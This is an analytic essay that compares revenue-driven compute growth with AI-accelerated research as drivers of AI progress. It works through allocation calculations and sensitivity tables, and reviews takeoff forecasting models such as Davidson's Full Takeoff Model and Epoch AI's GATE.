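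AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts how a leading company will divide its chips in 2027, when AI does much more of the research.

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
| Producing training data | 20% |
| Training runs | 20% |
| Serving customers | 20% |
| Running AI researchers | 5–10% |

In this forecast, the automated researchers need far fewer chips than their experiments do. Customers get a smaller share of compute than before, but more than 20 times the amount they got in 2024.

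### Dividing a fixed number of chips

Suppose a company has 100 chips, apart from those it reserves for final training. It uses 60 to serve customers, which earns $100 million a month, and the other 40 for experiments. It expects each month of research to bring in another $100 million later. If it doubled the chips for customers, it would have to cut prices by 20% to sell the extra capacity, so revenue would rise by only 60%. Research follows Greenblatt's formula. The table gives monthly values in millions of dollars.

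| Chips for customers | Chips for experiments | Revenue | Research, no AI | Total, no AI | Research, uplift of 2.5 | Total, uplift of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 122 | 73 | 195 | 121 | 243 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 166 | 266 |
| 50 | 50 | 88 | 111 | 199 | 183 | 271 |
| 40 | 60 | 76 | 120 | 196 | 199 | 275 |
| 32 | 68 | 65 | 127 | 192 | 210 | 275 |
| 10 | 90 | 30 | 144 | 174 | 238 | 268 |

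Without AI, the company does best with 40 chips for experiments. With an uplift of 2.5, it does best with about 68. Research then goes 2.1 times as fast as it did originally, but revenue falls by 35%. If the company kept 40 chips on experiments, research would go 1.66 times as fast.

Moving the chips raises the company's total only from 266 to 275, or less than 4%. The loss is immediate, and the company only expects the revenue that would make up for it. At the elasticity of 0.5 between Anthropic's revenue and its compute spending, a 35% drop in revenue would eventually reduce compute spending by about 19%. A company that has to pay for its chips out of sales might therefore reasonably leave the split almost unchanged.

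The example also assumes that AI raises only the value of experiments, but a better model is worth more to customers too. If revenue per chip also rose by 66%, the best split would stay at 60 and 40. AI shifts the best split towards research only if it raises the value of experiments by a larger percentage than it raises revenue per chip.

Anthropic's figures are hard to explain on this basis alone. Its revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers rose from a little over $1 to almost $7 in a year, yet the share of its compute used to serve them fell. Perhaps it could not have sold much more at those prices, although it was short of capacity for part of 2026. Otherwise, it must have valued a dollar of research compute more than the sales that dollar could have brought in, which would fit a company that expects to lose unless it closes the research loop.

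Rapid growth in compute makes the choice between experiments and customers less painful. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the company in the example had 400 chips a year later and gave 68% of them to experiments, it would still have 128 for customers, more than twice as many as at the start. Its revenue would not fall, though it would grow more slowly than if customers got a larger share of the chips.

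AI companies can also outbid other users of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. But bidding raises prices. Anthropic co-founder Clark points to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute could become at least ten times as expensive in the coming years. At ten times the price, the same revenue would buy a tenth of the chips, and companies without long-term contracts would face a much harder choice between serving customers and doing research.

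Governments or companies could also set the split deliberately. Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety research and capping the share that research agents can use. Dean and Larsen propose slowing AI progress by moving chips from research to customers. In their invented example, research that improves capabilities falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Under the price assumption above, that would nearly double revenue. Such a rule would weaken the research loop but strengthen the revenue loop, because the company could use the extra money to buy more chips. To keep research from growing again, the rule would have to limit the amount of research compute as well as its share.

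### Models that only the staff can use

A company can run its research loop on a model it does not sell. Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude Mythos Preview when the company polled them about it in March 2026, and Anthropic released the model to selected organisations in April. Until then, the model could speed up research but brought in no revenue.

A longer delay can be expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. If a new model would have raised that by 20%, keeping it internal for the whole quarter would have cost $3.4 billion, about a third of the company's compute spending that quarter. The research loop would have continued at full speed, but the lost revenue would have led to smaller chip orders later.

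The loss may be smaller for the most powerful models, because many customers prefer cheaper ones. The software developer and blogger Willison cites a *Financial Times* story reporting that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July. A company can also use its strongest model to produce training data for a smaller one that it sells, so the strongest model may increase revenue even if it earns nothing directly.

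If chips are scarce, keeping a model internal also frees the chips that customers would have used to run it. The company can use them for experiments or to sell more access to its older models. But competitors will eventually surpass those models. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would cover only about two thirds of the compute payments due over the following year, so the company could not let sales stagnate for long without using up investors' money.

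If companies keep their best models internal for longer, sales and public releases will become less useful as signs of how fast AI is improving. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how companies distribute their compute and what share of their research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. OpenAI's November 2026 update on its research includes a similar comparison, between internal agent use and the cost of human labour. If these measures rose while sales stayed flat, that could be an early sign that the research loop was speeding up using unreleased models.

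## A worked calculation with each loop switched off in turn

We can compare the two loops by switching off each in turn and calculating how much AI progress would slow. A small model is enough for this, and a reader can check it with a calculator. Several of its inputs are guesses, so the results depend on those assumptions and are not measurements of any company.

### The model

Suppose that training compute grows 4-fold a year and that software efficiency would grow 3-fold a year without help from AI. That is 2 doublings a year from compute and 1.585 from software. A labour uplift of u multiplies the software growth by u^0.55, with Greenblatt's exponent for labour:

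doublings of effective compute a year = 2 + 1.585 × u^0.55

Suppose also that half of compute's 2 doublings depend on growing revenue, while investors and cheaper chips provide the rest. If revenue stops growing, the company loses 1 doubling a year. If its researchers lose their AI tools, u falls to 1. With an uplift of 2, the sums are:

both loops running: 2 + 1.585 × 1.464 = 4.32

no revenue loop: 1 + 2.32 = 3.32, a loss of 23%

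no research loop: 2 + 1.585 = 3.585, a loss of 17%

With an uplift of 10, cutting the revenue loop reduces total growth by 13%, and cutting the research loop reduces it by 53%. The revenue loop still provides 1 doubling a year, but total growth is 7.6 doublings instead of 4.3. The two reductions are equal at an uplift u of about 2.4, where 1.585 × (u^0.55 − 1) = 1.

That is within the range of 2 to 3 that the evidence suggests for Anthropic in mid-2026, so on these assumptions the loops were about equally important. A much higher uplift is possible for late 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled. If AI caused this by improving software, software progress must have sped up 2- to 3-fold. Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important, so the labour uplift must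 be the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9. Improvements also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the current uplift is about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. In the model above, progress doubles at an uplift of 8.6.

### Counting the lost experiments

So far, the calculation has treated revenue as paying only for training runs, but it also pays for experiments. Suppose experiment compute normally grows 4-fold a year but only doubles when revenue stops growing. After a year, the company has half the experiment compute it would have had, and with an exponent of 0.45, software improves 0.5^0.45 = 0.73 times as fast.

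| Labour uplift | Doublings a year, both loops | Loss without revenue loop, training only | Loss without revenue loop, experiments included | Loss without research loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 28% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 23% | 38% | 17% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 20% | 36% | 27% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 17% | 35% | 39% |
| 10 | 7.6 | 13% | 33% | 53% |

The losses are now equal when

1.585 × 0.732 × u^0.55 = 1 + 1.585

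This gives a break-even uplift of about 4.3. Anthropic's uplift in mid-2026 was probably below that, so on these assumptions a year without revenue growth would have slowed the company more than losing its AI tools. At Cotra's figure of 10, losing the tools would have slowed it more.

When the calculation includes experiments, the share of growth lost by switching off the revenue loop hardly falls as the uplift rises, because faster researchers lose more when they run short of chips. The losses from switching off each loop therefore overlap. At an uplift of 2.5, switching off the revenue loop removes 37% of growth and switching off the research loop removes 22%, but switching off both removes 53%, less than the 59% sum.

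The shortage of chips also worsens each year. After two years without revenue growth, the company would have a quarter of the experiment compute it would otherwise have had, and the point of equality would rise to 7.6, though existing contracts would delay this.

In Kwa's example, compute grows 8-fold in two years while the labour uplift reaches 3.52, which makes research 5.1 times as fast. Compute accounts for a factor of 2.5 and labour for a factor of 2.0.

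### Current estimates of compute and software growth

Training compute for the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The 4-fold growth in this calculation is at the low end of that interval.

Estimates for software vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar ones: the compute needed halves every 8 months (2.8-fold a year), about 3-fold a year from Gundlach and others, and about 4-fold from Anthropic's chief executive. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds about 3.5-fold. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, which counts gains from later stages of training, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

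The post's author has little confidence in any of the individual estimates. Researchers often don't know how much compute a company used for a model, and few benchmarks stay useful for long enough to compare models from different years. One of the author's papers assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. A critic calculated that this could have made the paper's estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

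MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. That rate is probably too high for this calculation, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Catching up with the best models then takes much less compute, but this doesn't help a company that already has the best model train a better one.

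With training compute growing 5-fold a year and everything else as before, the points of equality are:

| Software growth a year without AI | Uplift at which losses are equal, training only | Experiments included |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 50-fold | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The research loop matters more when software grows faster, because AI then has more progress to speed up. With 10-fold software growth and an uplift of 2.5, removing the AI tools cuts growth by 28%. Removing the revenue loop cuts it by 15% if only training loses compute, and by 36% if experiments do too.

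The model's input is software growth without AI help, but some of the 10-fold growth may already be due to AI. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt guesses that AI made engineers at AI companies work 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026. If the whole labour uplift was 1.4 when software was growing 10-fold, growth without AI would have been 6.8-fold, and the points of equality would be 1.9 and 3.7. Greenblatt also guesses that software provides perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress. With compute growing 5-fold a year, a 60% share would require software to grow about 11-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess, but an 80% share would require more than 600-fold.

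### Software gains that come from larger training runs

The calculation assumes that better methods come from research, but some measured software progress may instead come from using existing methods in larger training runs. The Epoch AI newsletter post describes an experiment comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large.

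If that trend continued, 4-fold annual growth in training compute would raise the transformer's advantage 1.8-fold a year without any new research. That is 0.83 doublings a year, about half of the 1.585 in the model. If half of software growth does come from larger runs in this way, AI tools can speed up only the other half, and a company that loses its revenue loop also loses some of the gains from scale. The point of equality then rises from 2.4 to 6.3, or from 4.3 to 11 with experiments included.

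This would be a large correction, but there is little evidence for it. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large. The post also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better training data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

Better data would not necessarily favour the research loop, though. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where models learn to do tasks. Researchers with AI tools can make some of this data, but a company without growing revenue would have less money to buy the rest.

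### How much compute growth depends on revenue

The least certain input is revenue's share of compute growth, assumed here to be half, but its upper limit is easier to estimate. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training the largest models grows 3.5-fold a year, or 1.81 doublings, while their training compute grows 5-fold, or 2.32 doublings. Higher spending can therefore explain at most 78% of compute growth. Most of the rest comes from better chips, as performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

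Revenue would account for the full 78% of compute growth only if spending could not grow without it. If revenue accounts for half of compute growth, it is responsible for about 64% of the growth in spending. That 64% was probably too high for Anthropic in early 2025, when sales could have covered at most half of its compute bill, and may be too low for 2026, when they covered 92%. But investors could replace some missing revenue for a while, so even a company that pays for all its compute from sales might lose less than 78% of its compute growth.

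A company can also increase training compute by using the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year unless companies added chips faster. If they did, the revenue-dependent share would probably rise, because the extra chips cost money.

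The supply of chips could slow growth further. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, but the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If a company's compute grew at that rate, extra revenue would add less, and the research loop would overtake the revenue loop at a lower uplift.

### Which assumptions matter most

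Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others at their original values: compute growing 4-fold, software 3-fold, and half of compute growth dependent on revenue.

| Change | Uplift at which losses are equal, training only | Experiments included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Revenue-dependent share is 25% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Revenue-dependent share is 78% | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.9 | 2.7 |
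| Exponents are 0.7 for labour, 0.3 for experiment compute | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Exponents are 0.3 for labour, 0.7 for experiment compute | 5.1 | 26 |
| Half of software growth comes from larger training runs | 6.3 | 11 |
| The uplift has been constant for many years | 6.1 | 64 |

The exponents matter most among the ordinary inputs. If experiment compute has an exponent of 0.7, even an uplift of 10 does not make the research loop more important once experiments are included, but an uplift of 3 does if labour has the higher exponent.

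The last row includes diminishing returns, which by then have brought software growth back to 1.585 doublings a year. If the company then lost its AI tools, unaided staff would have to work on harder problems, so growth would fall below 1.585 for a time. The drop could not exceed 1.585 doublings a year, however large the uplift had been, whereas without diminishing returns it would have no upper limit.

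Uplift at AI companies has been rising quickly, so the last row is an extreme case. For a rising uplift, an equation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is more useful. It gives the pace to which software growth settles when research inputs keep growing at steady rates. With Greenblatt's exponents, it becomes:

software growth = k × (0.45 × growth of experiment compute + 0.55 × growth of labour)

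The constant k is larger when the difficulty of finding improvements rises more slowly. Suppose experiment compute grows 4-fold a year and the number of researchers doubles. In doublings, the bracket is then 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.45, and k must be 1.09 to produce the original 1.585 doublings of software a year.

If the revenue loop stops, training compute and experiment compute each lose 1 doubling a year. The loss of experiment compute reduces software progress by 1.09 × 0.45 = 0.49 doublings, so the total loss is 1.49 doublings a year. The research loop adds 1.09 × 0.55 = 0.60 doublings for each doubling of the uplift. For the two loops to contribute equally, the uplift would have to grow by 1.49 / 0.60 = 2.5 doublings, or 5.6-fold, every year. If the company hired no additional researchers, k would be 1.76 rather than 1.09, and the uplift would have to grow 3.6-fold a year.

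Kwa's figures for merged code imply that the uplift at Anthropic rose by about 80% in half a year, or 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the research loop would add about 1.0 doubling a year, still less than the revenue loop's 1.49. This comparison applies only once growth has settled. The paper puts the half-life of the adjustment at a matter of months, but Forethought's middle estimates imply closer to a year. A recent jump in uplift can therefore make the research loop more important than the revenue loop for a year or two, even if the uplift later grows too slowly to keep it ahead.

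## Forecasting models in which investment responds to AI

The calculation above relies on an assumption about how much of compute's growth depends on revenue. Some forecasting models calculate this instead, by making spending on AI depend on what AI can do. Tom Davidson built the first detailed one, the Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published in 2023. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds more economics to the same approach. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition under which the loops make growth accelerate.

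All three models use the output of the whole economy in place of revenue, and none represents an AI company with customers and rivals. Winning customers from a competitor explains part of Anthropic's growth, but it would add nothing in these models.

| Model | What takes the place of revenue | How AI speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | World output, and a share of it for AI that grows faster once AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks | AI takes over research tasks one by one |
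| *GATE* | World output, which a planner divides between consumption and investment | Only by making the world richer, which pays for more research |
| Davidson and colleagues | Output that finances research | Automation in one field of research makes other fields more productive |

### The Full Takeoff Model

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson asked how many years would pass between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them. The report weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if firms could profitably adapt their work to it within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks could raise annual world output by about $10 trillion, or roughly a tenth.

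The method is to divide a distance by a speed. Davidson's best guess for the distance is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20% of them. Anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible to Davidson. The speed comes from three quantities:

effective compute of the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

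This is the same identity as before, except that it splits training compute into the price of computation and the money spent on it. The model therefore includes improvements in chips, which are part of neither the revenue loop nor the research loop.

**How AI speeds up research.** *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has separate production functions for software research, hardware research, and ordinary goods and services. Each combines people, machines and AI in the CES form and divides cognitive work into many tasks. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task gets a quarter more people at 20% automation, twice as many at 50%, and ten times as many at 90%. Progress therefore speeds up most as automation nears completion, although the tasks that AI cannot yet do still limit total output.

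Investors put part of the world's output into chips, training runs and research, but economic growth alone adds little to this investment. If world output is 10% larger at 20% automation, an unchanged share of it buys only 10% more compute. Without more machines or better technology, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold. In the model, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute requires much better software and chips, and investors must also devote a larger share of the economy to AI.

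Both loops increase effective compute, spending by buying chips and research by improving software and chips. The size of the largest training run then determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing power available for running models determines how many AI workers can do them. Those workers produce the next year's research and output.

### What happens without AI automation

Open Philanthropy's summary gives the results with and without automation.

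| Version | Years from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automation | 5 |
| Median when the inputs vary | 2.9 |

The simple estimate assumes that investors raise their spending but AI does no useful work, as if developers only demonstrated it. Effective compute grows about 5-fold a year at first, slowing to 2.5-fold once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's AI chips. The full model includes further delays, which raise the estimate to 12 years.

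Automation cuts those 12 years to 5. Removing automation comes close to switching off the research loop, but it also removes AI's contribution to world output, and with it some of the money for chips. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. At the average pace of the 12-year version, effective compute would grow 46-fold in five years. Automation must account for the remaining factor of 215, or nearly eight doublings. A fourfold rise in output, with the same share spent on AI, would pay for two of them. Most of the acceleration in this version therefore probably comes from faster research on software and chips. The split is approximate because a richer economy also pays for more research, and output could grow more than fourfold as people build more machines.

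This result doesn't mean the research loop is more important in every sense, because the 12-year version already includes investors' growing enthusiasm for AI, which would count towards the revenue loop if better models caused it. In the Full Takeoff Model, that enthusiasm accounts for much of the steady growth, and automated research causes most of the acceleration.

The median falls further, from 5 years to 2.9, for two reasons. If full automation is easy, there is less room for a long gap between 20% and 100% automation, which lowers the median to about 4 years. Research on software and chips may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which removes roughly another year. This second adjustment tests the effect of a stronger research loop, though it strengthens chip research as well as software research.

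The transition takes less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The shortest transitions mostly combine a small gap with a lot of room to put more of the world's chips into one training run, or begin when AI has already automated much of AI research. Either loop can therefore produce a fast transition in this model. After allowing for effects the model leaves out, Davidson estimates a median of 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

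Some of Davidson's inputs are out of date. He assumed that software efficiency doubled about once a year, but the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggest it has at least tripled each year. Those estimates imply that effective compute has been growing about 12-fold a year. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.7 years without acceleration, provided that chip supply and spending keep up.

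### The spending wake-up

In the model, investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and spending on AI grows faster from then on. Investment therefore does not rise smoothly with AI's earnings. People earn roughly $50 trillion a year worldwide, so AI at that threshold could do work worth about $3 trillion a year.

Actual investors seem to have moved earlier than Davidson's model assumes. By his estimate, automating even 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 ran at $68 billion a year, about a seventh of that, yet the company had signed compute contracts worth $900.9 billion by November. Including other companies' sales would raise the total, but probably not to $3 trillion.

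The comparison isn't conclusive, because the threshold depends on what AI could do, not on what customers pay for. Many firms haven't yet adapted their work to use models that could already do it, and customers usually pay less for a product than it is worth to them. AI might therefore have passed the 6% threshold while its makers earned a small fraction of $3 trillion, which makes the rule hard to test. And because AI's abilities only grow, investors in the model who have woken up to AI never revert, even if revenue disappoints or customers stop buying.

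The way the model sets the threshold creates a separate problem. The user chooses how much compute full automation needs and how much less 20% automation needs. The code then sets every other level's distance from full automation, on a logarithmic scale, as a fixed multiple of the gap between these two. A wider gap therefore also pushes the 10% and 5% levels further below the 20% level, so changing the difficulty of the hardest tasks also changes the difficulty of the easiest ones.

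A user might decide that full automation needs 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson's best guess, but leave the requirement for 20% automation unchanged.

| Share of tasks automated | Training compute needed, best guess | Full automation 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 |

The compute needed for 5% automation falls by a factor of 12, although the user has learned nothing about easy tasks, and the wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. The opposite change has an equally strange effect. If a single trick could take AI from 20% to 100% automation with hardly any extra compute, the code makes the easy tasks harder, and the investors' wake-up comes about three years later.

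Setting the lower levels as fixed fractions of the 20% level removes this flaw, because the wake-up then no longer depends on how hard the last tasks are. The flaw affects the date of the investment boom more than the headline figure of three years, which is measured from 20%. But the boom's date can also affect that figure, because an earlier boom uses up more of the easy growth in chips before AI reaches 20%.

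It also weakens one of Davidson's general conclusions. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower transition means full automation arrives sooner, because weaker AI systems have more time to speed up AI development. That follows if only the length of the transition changes. In practice, the same obstacle could cause several changes at once. For instance, if firms find AI hard to fit into their work, the transition will be slow, but AI will also earn less and help researchers less. Both loops would then weaken, and full automation may come later.

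### How *GATE* turns investment into automation

*GATE* (2025) keeps Davidson's link between effective compute and automation but replaces the wake-up with a deliberate choice of how much to invest. It has three modules.

The first module turns money into effective compute. A hypothetical planner can buy chips or pay for research that improves chips or software. The second module turns effective compute into automation. More training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and more inference compute lets more "digital workers" do each of them. Within limits, ten to a hundred times as much inference compute can make up for a training run a tenth of the size. The third module combines digital workers, people, machines and land to produce the world's output. The planner then divides that output between consumption and further investment, and the cycle repeats.

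Chips and software meet in one equation:

growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of software efficiency − depreciation + new chips as a share of existing ones

Better software increases the effective compute of every existing chip, whereas better chip designs only help with new purchases. Chips depreciate by about 30% a year, so investors have to keep buying them to maintain the stock. If they stopped buying but software efficiency continued to double every 16 months, effective compute would still grow by about a quarter each year.

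*GATE* also makes fast growth expensive. The cost of new chips rises steeply when the world tries to add many at once, because factories take around two years to build and need equipment that few companies make. The paper's formula for this has two settings, a time scale and an exponent above 2. With a time scale of one year and an exponent of 3, the cost per chip would be:

| New chips each year, as a share of existing ones | Cost per chip, compared with slow growth | Extra chips from 1% more spending |
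|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 2.3 | 0.6% |
| 300% | 7.0 | 0.4% |

In the example of Anthropic's revenue loop, 1% more spending buys 0.9% more chips. That assumption is reasonable for one company that can outbid others. For the whole industry, in a year when the stock of chips doubles, 0.6% would be closer with these settings, which would reduce the strength of the loop from 0.29 to 0.19.

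### A model without a research loop

In *GATE*, AI does not make AI research more productive. Software improves according to

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × (software efficiency)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

This has the same form as Forethought's equation, with θ and φ in place of a and β, but its only input is money. It has no term for AI labour, and the paper states that the current version does not cover the automation of research, so AI helps research only by making the world richer. If AI raised world output by 10% and the planner kept the same share for software research, software progress would be 6% faster with a λ of 0.6. In Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 2.5 makes software research 66% faster with no extra spending.

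The two optional extensions do not add a research loop either. One makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go, and the other reduces the effect of each dollar spent on research. *GATE* is therefore less like Davidson's Full Takeoff Model than it has often seemed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both models split AI research into tasks and forecast how AI automates them. The Full Takeoff Model does this, but the equations in *GATE* do not.

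Epoch AI left research labour out because, if AI gradually replaces researchers, a company's total research budget matters more than how much of it goes to people. A user who expects this can choose a higher λ. But λ stays constant throughout a simulation, so raising it to represent automated research gives the planner that advantage from the first day, before AI has automated anything.

Greenblatt, who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI, thought it showed how AI revenue pays for chip factories better than earlier models did. But Greenblatt could not see how it accounted for AI getting better at research, and even its fast scenario was much slower than the pace Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt also noted that *GATE* gives no compute to experiments. Its planner divides chips only between training models and running them, so research and customers never compete for the same chips.

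The model is therefore useful for showing how the revenue loop works without the research loop. Even with modest returns to research, Epoch AI finds that the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. That result assumes that enough compute can eventually automate any task, and Epoch AI warns that the figures depend on such assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

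### Why a planner invests differently from a company

The planner in *GATE* chooses investment to maximize the average household's consumption over the whole future, giving less weight to later consumption. It therefore invests enormous sums before AI earns much. Spending on compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. On the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. That yearly sum is more than 20 times the total Anthropic has promised to pay for compute up to 2045.

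A company could not do this even if it shared the planner's expectations. It has to raise the money from customers, lenders or shareholders, and it can go bankrupt if revenue comes late. Amodei's policy of ordering chips for a low-growth case makes sense for Anthropic, but a planner who owns the whole economy has no creditors to repay. In the revenue loop, investment follows sales, with investors covering part of the gap, whereas in *GATE* investment can come many years before sales.

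The planner also counts different benefits than a company does. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and is worth $300 million to the world, but competitors copy the result and the company that pays for it earns only $80 million. The planner would fund this project, but the company wouldn't. The company would spend $100 million on a project that only moves $150 million of profit from a rival to itself, which the planner wouldn't fund.

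Golub, an economist who also reviewed the model, explains that a planner and a market would choose the same investment if markets were complete and nobody's research benefited or harmed anyone else. But AI research has both effects on others. Golub notes that companies may invest too little because others copy their ideas, or too much because they hope to dominate a winner-take-most market. Companies also don't bear all the risks that AI creates, so it isn't obvious that the world gets too little AI research.

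*GATE*'s extensions address only part of this. The extension for research benefits divides research spending by a number the user chooses, to represent companies that capture only part of the value. Epoch AI admits that this also makes the research less effective, which is harsher than intended because a real company's discovery is worth just as much to the world when competitors copy it.

The extension for uncertainty represents investors better, although its planner still has no competitors and never runs out of cash. The planner considers several possible futures that look the same at first. In one, more compute leads to full automation, while in the others, progress stops at some lower level. Each time a larger training run automates more tasks, the planner rules out the futures in which progress would already have stopped, and invests with more confidence. Better models attract money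 by changing expectations, as they do when a strong release helps an AI company sell shares.

### A network of research fields

Both earlier models have to be solved by computer, which makes it hard to see why progress accelerates in a given simulation. Davidson and colleagues look for a general answer by treating research as a network of fields, such as software and chip design, in which progress and automation in one field raise the productivity of research in others. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning its rate keeps rising, if the feedback between fields outweighs diminishing returns.

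They distinguish two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, better AI improves research in AI and in other fields. This is a broader version of the research loop, because it includes AI's help with chip design. In the economic loop, research raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. This is the revenue loop for a whole economy.

A network can accelerate even if no single field could do so alone. Take an invented example with two fields.

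| A 1% improvement in | leads to a further improvement in software of | and in chips of |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Chips | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Software falls 0.3 short of sustaining itself and chips fall 0.6 short. But each also helps the other, and together they keep going if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two shortfalls:

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, compared with 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

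If software's effect on itself were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the second product would be 0.24 and growth would fade. Extra funding from higher output could make up the 0.1 difference. The economic loop can therefore determine whether growth accelerates, even though it is much weaker than the other loop.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to recent trends in AI, AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a "singularity" follows within six years. Mathematically, this means that output would become infinite at a definite date, which happens when each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last. In Forethought's example of full automation, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Real growth would reach physical limits long before then, so the date is better read as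 the point by which the model no longer applies.

The six-year period begins once software research no longer needs people, so it does not show how soon a singularity could follow from the partial automation of 2026. The result also does not separate the effects of the two loops, since both are running and the 5% elsewhere strengthens each of them. Cunningham and colleagues built a similar model with economic feedback, but they leave it to future work to estimate whether actual AI development meets the model's condition for acceleration.

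### What the condition implies under partial automation

The condition depends on the combined strength of the feedbacks, so growth could start to accelerate before AI does all the research. Combining Forethought's equation for software progress with the earlier estimate of the revenue loop gives a rough idea of when this could happen.

Let f be the share of research labour that AI has automated, and let AI labour grow with both software efficiency and the number of chips. The staff stays the same size. Let ε be the percentage by which the stock of chips eventually grows when software gets 1% better. Without a revenue loop, ε is zero. With a loop of strength 0.29, it comes to 0.41% after all the turns. The growth rate of software is then proportional to software raised to the power

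λ × [α × f × (1 + ε) + (1 − α) × ε] − β

with Forethought's middle estimates of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. If this power is positive, progress speeds up as software improves. If it is negative, progress slows down. The table shows how fast software grows after it has doubled, compared with before.

| Research labour automated | No revenue loop | Revenue loop of strength 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.92 |
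| 50% | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 1.04 | 1.23 |

With half of research labour automated, neither loop alone is enough to make progress accelerate. The research loop alone raises the figure from 0.84 to 0.93 and the revenue loop alone raises it to 0.92, so they matter about equally. Together they raise it just above 1. Without the revenue loop, AI has to automate 83% of research labour before progress accelerates, and adding that loop lowers the share to 30%.

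Each 0.1 increase in the strength of the revenue loop lowers the required share of automated research labour by 18 percentage points. At a strength of 0.58, which applies if compute spending grows in proportion to revenue, progress would accelerate with no automated research. This result is hard to believe for the next few years, and it assumes that revenue turns into chips immediately and that chip makers can always supply them. At 0.19, the figure for an industry that has to double its stock of chips in a year, AI would have to automate about half of research labour for progress to accelerate.

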